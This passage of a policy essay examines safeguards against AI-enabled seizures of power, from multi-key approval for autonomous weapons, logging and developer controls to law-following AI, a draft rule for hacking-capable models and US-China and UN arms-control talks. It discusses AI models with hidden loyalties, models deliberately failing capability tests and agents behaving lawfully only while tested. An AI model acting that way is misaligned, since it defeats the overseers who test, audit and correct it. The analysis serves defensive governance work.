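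Sharing access among the branches of government would let Congress or a court examine the president's use of AI with equally good tools. If rival companies also had access, one could use its model to search another's for hidden loyalties. Armies could also buy from several suppliers, so that no single corrupt company could control every weapon.

A holder could defeat these arrangements while appearing to comply. A president could give Congress the same model but only a hundredth of the computing power. A company could send its rivals an older version. Several arms manufacturers could all use one developer's AI to design their weapons, so a loyalty hidden in that AI would affect all of them. A sharing rule therefore has to specify the version, the delay and the amount of computing power, and account for which developers the suppliers themselves rely on.

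### Requiring several people to agree

Autonomous weapons could require approval from several people before they act on a major order, much as a bomber crew needs a code held by someone else to use some nuclear weapons. Suppose three officials hold keys and any two must agree. If each has a 10 percent chance of going along with an unlawful order, independently of the others, there is a 2.8 percent chance that at least two will. This system would also be less vulnerable to one official being unreachable than a system with a single commander, although getting a second approval takes time.

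A president who can dismiss all three keyholders can get around the need for their consent by replacing anyone who refuses. At least one keyholder should therefore work for another branch of government. Forethought suggests that a court could have a chance to veto unlawful orders.

A cap on how much autonomous force one person may command works similarly. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed robots, nobody may directly command more than 200, and a plotter needs 1,000. At least five commanders would have to take part. A general could still direct all 10,000, but only through human officers who could refuse. The cap stops working if AI replaces those officers or if a hacker takes over the robots directly.

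A cap limited to official weapons would also miss general-purpose robots and drone factories, which Forethought warns a company could quickly convert to military use. Forethought also suggests a ban on AI weapons firing at citizens inside the country, and mentions geofencing, which would stop weapons from working outside approved areas. Both would need protection against tampering, since a plotter would try to change the map of approved areas.

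Another proposal is a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Whoever controls the switch could also disable robots that would resist a coup, so it needs several keyholders as well.

### Records that outsiders can read

An AI system can automatically record every instruction it receives, whereas officials can give people illegal orders in unrecorded conversations. Forethought proposes that agencies keep these logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious activity to a special court or a congressional committee. AI systems also often write out their reasoning, which gives investigators more written material than they usually get from a person.

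An agency could prevent review of its AI logs by classifying them, switching off logging or producing more than anyone can read. AI can read them all, but the AI doing the review might have the same hidden loyalty as the system it is checking. It would be safer to send a copy immediately to another branch of government, which could search it with a different company's model. Logs still only help if someone is willing to act on them, and a congressional committee run by the president's party might not be. Forethought also calls for stronger protection for national security employees who report wrongdoing to Congress.

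### Rules inside the developer

Forethought proposes that a developer's staff access models without safeguards only through a monitored system, and that risky uses require approval from several people. Different teams should control different stages of training, and more than one person should review the code. A developer should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone can later check whether someone has altered the weights.

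These rules slow research down and leave a technical loophole, because engineers regularly retrain models as part of their work and retraining can remove safeguards. A fingerprint would show that the copy is different, but not whether the change was innocent. Forethought suggests allowing some of this work by default, comparing the logs with each employee's duties afterwards, and requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing.

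Senior executives are harder to restrain because they appoint the people who enforce the rules. Outside auditors can help if they can examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. A model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, so reassuring test results alone are not enough.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Some of these checks might be unnecessary if the AI itself refused illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their bosses into trouble.

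O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. But that law covers only a "person", so an AI warden could not be sued, and in some states the prisoner could not sue the government either. The threat of prison would not deter an AI. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless tests show that they reliably follow the law.

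Somebody has to decide which laws an AI agent must obey. O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters more that an agent obeys the Constitution and the law against murder than the rules on jaywalking, but they leave the full list open. Requiring obedience to every law could be a mistake. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that most laws assume human limits and only partial enforcement. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules.

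Existing law can also require too little. An act that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when millions of AI agents do it, and Forethought notes that building a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal. A sensible starting list might include existing laws on violence, hacking, surveillance, detention and elections, plus new bans on secret loyalties and on disabling oversight.

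The harder problem is who interprets the list. If AI agents follow the intentions of the people who wrote their instructions, a developer could gain enormous power. The US president can already issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If agents accept those interpretations, they will not stop a president who claims an illegal order is legal. If Congress requires agents to reject them, it may intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question unresolved.

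AI agents could instead predict how a court would rule. But courts never rule on many of the legal limits on the executive. An agent would also have to ignore ways of escaping punishment that do not make an act legal, such as bribing a judge or obtaining a presidential pardon. If agents deferred completely to judges, one district judge could change the behaviour of every agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Forethought worries that even a supreme court could stage a coup with agents that obeyed it unconditionally, and suggests training agents to predict what the court would decide in good faith. But this requires a judgement about good faith.

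Testing is also difficult, because an agent may behave lawfully only while being tested. Retraining could make it obey illegal orders, so law-following AI still needs controls on who has the weights.

Despite these problems, AI that refuses illegal orders is most useful in government. Few scholars at the workshop disputed that the threat of lawsuits will deter government AI less than it deters human officials. Such a system can also refuse a clearly illegal order before a court has time to hear a case. Its refusals will be least reliable in a constitutional crisis, when the law is in dispute.

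### Writing a rule for a model that can attack networks

The draft below shows how these remedies could fit together if Congress wanted to control models that can break into computer networks. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest defining possession of an AI agent as having its weights, and sketch a ban on knowingly possessing lawless agents, with listed exceptions. The draft takes the same approach to hacking models but also covers hosted access.

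| Part of the rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| What it controls | Any model that, with good tools and no safeguards, takes over a realistic test network at least once in 20 attempts. Modified copies remain controlled until a tester clears them. |
| Who may hold it | Licensed developers and cloud companies may have the weights. Approved network defenders and separate testers for Congress and the executive may use the model without safeguards. Everyone else may use it with them. |
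| What others may not do | Train, keep, copy or transfer such a model without a licence, or use it without safeguards. The ban also covers government agencies and developers' own staff. |
| Who decides | A commission of five members, with no more than three from one party. It publishes its criteria, decides within 14 days and gives reasons. Applicants can appeal to a judge. |
| What happens to violators | Prison for people who knowingly break the rule, and fines or loss of a licence for companies. |

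The rule allows 20 attempts because an attacker can run many copies of a model that usually fails. Developers would also need a provisional licence for any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, since the test comes only after training. Each model's listing would end after a year unless the commission renewed it, since by then a published model might well have the same abilities.

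Suppose an engineer at a licensed developer wants to sell the weights. A background check probably would not stop him, just as it probably would not have stopped Bruce Ivins. The licence should therefore require two people to approve any copy that leaves the secure system, and require records of who uses the model without safeguards. The engineer would then need an accomplice or a security flaw. His employer, his colleagues and the police would all want to stop him, so the rule should work fairly well, though imprisoning him after he succeeds would not recover the weights.

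The company's chief executive is harder to stop. She could make a loyal assistant the second approver, switch off the records, citing productivity, or have the model trained to fail all 20 attempts so that the rule does not cover it. The draft needs three changes. Internal use without safeguards should require approval from an outside auditor she cannot dismiss. The system should send its records directly to the commission. The auditor should be able to inspect the training process, with help from a rival company's model. With these changes the rule could restrain her, if the auditor is competent and the government is willing to enforce it.

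A head of government who wants to read his opponents' email has more options. He could fill the commission with allies, classify the operation, tell prosecutors to ignore it and pardon everyone involved. A US president might be able to remove commissioners even if the statute protected them from dismissal, because the Supreme Court has expanded presidents' power to remove officials in recent years. Unlike the machine-gun ban, the draft covers government agencies, but that would not stop a head of government who can choose not to enforce it.

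A technical lock would be stronger than a rule alone. Agencies could use the version of the model without safeguards only through a system that requires a second key, held by a judge, for targets inside the country. An agency defending its own network could start immediately and ask for approval within 24 hours. A president could call domestic spying defensive, but the judge would see the request by the next day.

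If an agency has the weights on its own secret computers, its engineers could bypass the lock. The rule should therefore require that outside hosts keep the weights used for domestic work. Military and intelligence agencies may still need their own copies for operations abroad. That exception remains the draft's greatest weakness, because an agency could use a copy meant for foreign enemies against domestic opponents.

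### When a ruler can ignore the law

The strongest objection to all these rules is that someone with enough power can ignore or rewrite them. Anyone who already has an army that will obey every order can do this. But a person usually has to gain control of such an army first, and during that time other people can still refuse to help.

Forethought similarly replies that many people who would seize power if it were easy may never try without the opportunity. Removing a safeguard can also hurt other powerful people, which gives them a reason to defend it. Forethought adds that even powerful leaders should support such rules because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is weaker, since a sitting president knows that he, not his opponents, commands the army.

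Forethought also argued in 2025 that some safeguards would last because governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in 2026 is evidence against relying on this, because it shows that a government can punish a supplier whose terms it cannot change. Limits in a statute and in the design of the system would be harder to remove than limits in one company's contract.

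A clear law also helps people coordinate. If Singh is right that soldiers try to join the winning side, a rule everyone knows in advance can lead them to expect that others will refuse an illegal order, as some commanders did in South Korea in 2024. AI systems have no such expectations unless their designers build in something similar.

Telling military AI to do nothing in a constitutional crisis is safe only if enough forces under human command remain to stop any systems that obey a plotter. In Davidson's example, the plotter wins because 90 percent of the systems do nothing while the other 10 percent obey him. A government that wants to rely on inaction should therefore keep those human-commanded forces until it has good evidence that its AI systems have no hidden loyalties.

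Congress would also need comparable AI of its own, and people who know how to use it, before a crisis. The second keys and outside records have to be built into the weapons and models when agencies buy them. A president who already controls the systems could veto a later law requiring these safeguards, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

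## Can such limits hold between states?

A country that limits its own army's AI may fall behind a rival that does not, and its legislature cannot make laws for the rival's army. States can limit each other only by agreement. They have done this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, using one model for nuclear weapons and another for the other two.

### A few holders, or none

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Like the American freeze on machine guns, the treaty accepted existing weapons and tried to stop the number of holders from growing.

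Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check that it is not diverting nuclear material to bombs. In exchange, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

The Biological Weapons Convention (1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) allow no one to hold the weapons they cover. Because germs and chemicals have peaceful uses, both treaties define a weapon largely by its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, for instance, but not in quantities needed only for an attack. The chemical treaty also requires members to destroy their stocks in front of inspectors. It lets police use tear gas against rioters but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare, so governments kept a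 coercive tool for use on their own citizens.

### How well the treaties worked

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. More than 60 years later there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining.

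The treaty probably only partly explains why few states have nuclear weapons. American military protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own, and enriching uranium is slow and expensive. Inspections had a serious gap at first. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Since 1997 the agency has asked members to accept a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work too.

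The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The treaty has never had inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

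The chemical treaty has a better record. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. The treaty has been less effective against undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

### What could inspectors see in AI?

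Training a frontier model leaves physical traces. A leading AI chip from 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of them 90 days. The chips would need tens of megawatts of electricity and a large building with heavy cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Few companies can make the chips, so governments could register each one at the factory.

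Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check the record.

Inspectors could catch a forbidden run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors read the logs of 100 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one took part is 1 − 0.968^100, or about 96 percent. This method fails if someone can falsify the logs or if the country has a large stock of unregistered chips, which is the same problem inspectors had in Iraq.

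China would also have to open its chip factories to inspectors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips they may legally buy, because China is building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Most of what happens after training is much harder to inspect. A model that takes up a terabyte fits in the memory of 13 such chips, so it could run on two ordinary eight-chip servers, which satellites would not detect. Further training can add hacking skills without another huge run, as happened with GLM-5.3. Inspectors can watch a furnace destroy a shell full of nerve gas, but they cannot confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a model.

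A ban that leaves no holders would therefore work poorly for AI models that already exist. A definition based on purpose would not help much, because every government could say that it keeps a hacking model to test its own networks. The nuclear approach is more promising, since inspectors could watch for new developers of the largest models. But countries without such models would want something in return, probably access to the peaceful benefits, and the existing holders would have to let inspectors into data centres that also do secret military work.

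### China's draft export ban

No treaty of this kind exists for AI, but China has proposed a national rule on offensive tools. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 23 of these concern AI, and the draft would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17. The six include AI for network attacks, AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and certain agents for sensitive settings such as defence and core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws could be exported with a licence because defenders use it too.

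In an explanation reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), China's commerce ministry warns that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and military and government systems. It names "non-state actors" among those who must not get them.

The draft rules would require a licence for large general-purpose models that meet any one of three tests: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or "global leading capability". ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and that only four exceeded two trillion parameters. None of those four was from Z.ai, so its GLM-5.3 would fall below both numerical thresholds despite its skill at writing exploits. The capability test might cover it, because that test applies to models in the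 world's top ten on measures that include specialised skills, but the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

The exceptions are broad. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, so GLM-5.3's published weights would stay available. Developers would get automatic approval to publish a licensed technology as open source. ChinaTalk points out that developers also have an incentive to release large models before the rule becomes final. Foreigners could still use licensed models through a website or app, because the ministry does not count this as an export. It is less clear whether a developer could offer one of the banned hacking tools this way.

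One part already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before selling any of the 40 technologies abroad or licensing them to foreign users. This gives Beijing a record of who receives Chinese model weights under contract. The United States has no such record for American models.

### Why export bans leave domestic holders alone

An export ban applies when something crosses a border, so a Chinese company, police force or army unit would need no export licence to build a hacking model and keep it in China. A criminal gang there would not need one either, though Chinese law separately punishes people who supply hacking tools.

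This suits a government that wants the capability for itself. Ding and Anderson report that Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg Beijing increasingly sees these skills as strategic assets. The ministry's concern about non-state actors may well be sincere, but the draft would also keep the tools for Chinese agencies and deny them to foreign ones.

Chinese developers have gone further than the draft requires. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. These decisions affect Chinese customers as well as foreign ones, so they restrict more people than an export ban would.

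It is hard to say how much difference it makes when developers limit their models' attack skills. The developers can keep unrestricted versions for themselves or for the state, and anyone who has a model's weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing attack material from training a good compromise but "not perfect". Older models also remain in use. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

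### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments say they both want to keep these tools from private attackers. In May 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would agree on a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

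The next agreement between the United States and China, in September, was more modest. According to both official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, neither of which restricts what anyone may have or do.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Washington would need a quick way to say that it had not ordered an attack. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they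 tell each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, AsiaOne reports. In the same interview, he said the agreement covered "major" military operations, which is much narrower. A drone that chooses and kills one soldier would break the broad version but probably not the narrow one. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

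Either version restricts only how autonomous weapons are used, since both armies could keep them. There is also no announced way to check compliance. After an attack, an outsider could not easily tell whether an officer had considered the target or approved it in two seconds.

An AI arms control treaty looks distant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks such a treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

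### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a new rule.

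At its review conference in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the talks ended on 21 November with an instruction "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force.

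The work will take another two years. The conference's president, Julien Thoeni, said it would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That distinction would be useful, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they accepted it.

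The countries that want a ban could instead write their own treaty outside the convention. Others did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and both treaties forbid members to keep or use the weapons. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Members can also leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave, especially if their likely enemies had not joined.

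### Could two national bans work without a treaty?

Rival states have adopted parallel export controls before. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then privately agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. They signed no treaty, and each country applied the conditions through its own law. The agreement helped because there were few suppliers and both superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. It did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands, helped Pakistan build its bomb and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

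Frontier AI has few suppliers, most of them in the United States and China. A promise not to publish dangerous weights is unusually easy to check, because the other side can download and test whatever is published. American officials already do this with Chinese models, and Chinese officials can do the same with American ones. Neither country needs to let inspectors into its data centres. A secret transfer to a friendly government would be much harder to detect.

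At present, however, the two countries control different things. In June the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export, while American export law generally does not cover published weights. China's draft covers weights, though it makes many of them easy to publish, and excludes most hosted use. A foreign criminal could seek whichever kind of access the weaker rule allowed. Both governments would need to control dangerous weights before publication and require hosts to stop customers from using models for attacks.

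Even if two countries adopt matching rules, a leak in either one could give criminals access. If each country has an 80 percent chance of keeping a new hacking capability from criminals for six months, and the chances are independent, the chance that both succeed is 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). A capable developer in a third country would lower that further. National bans would also be easy to repeal. If Chinese developers began losing foreign customers to American ones, or the reverse, the government of the country losing business would have a strong reason to relax its rule.

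Parallel bans could still give defenders some time against criminals, but they would not restrain the governments themselves. China and the United States could both obey the bans while using the best hacking models on each other's networks and using AI to watch their own citizens.
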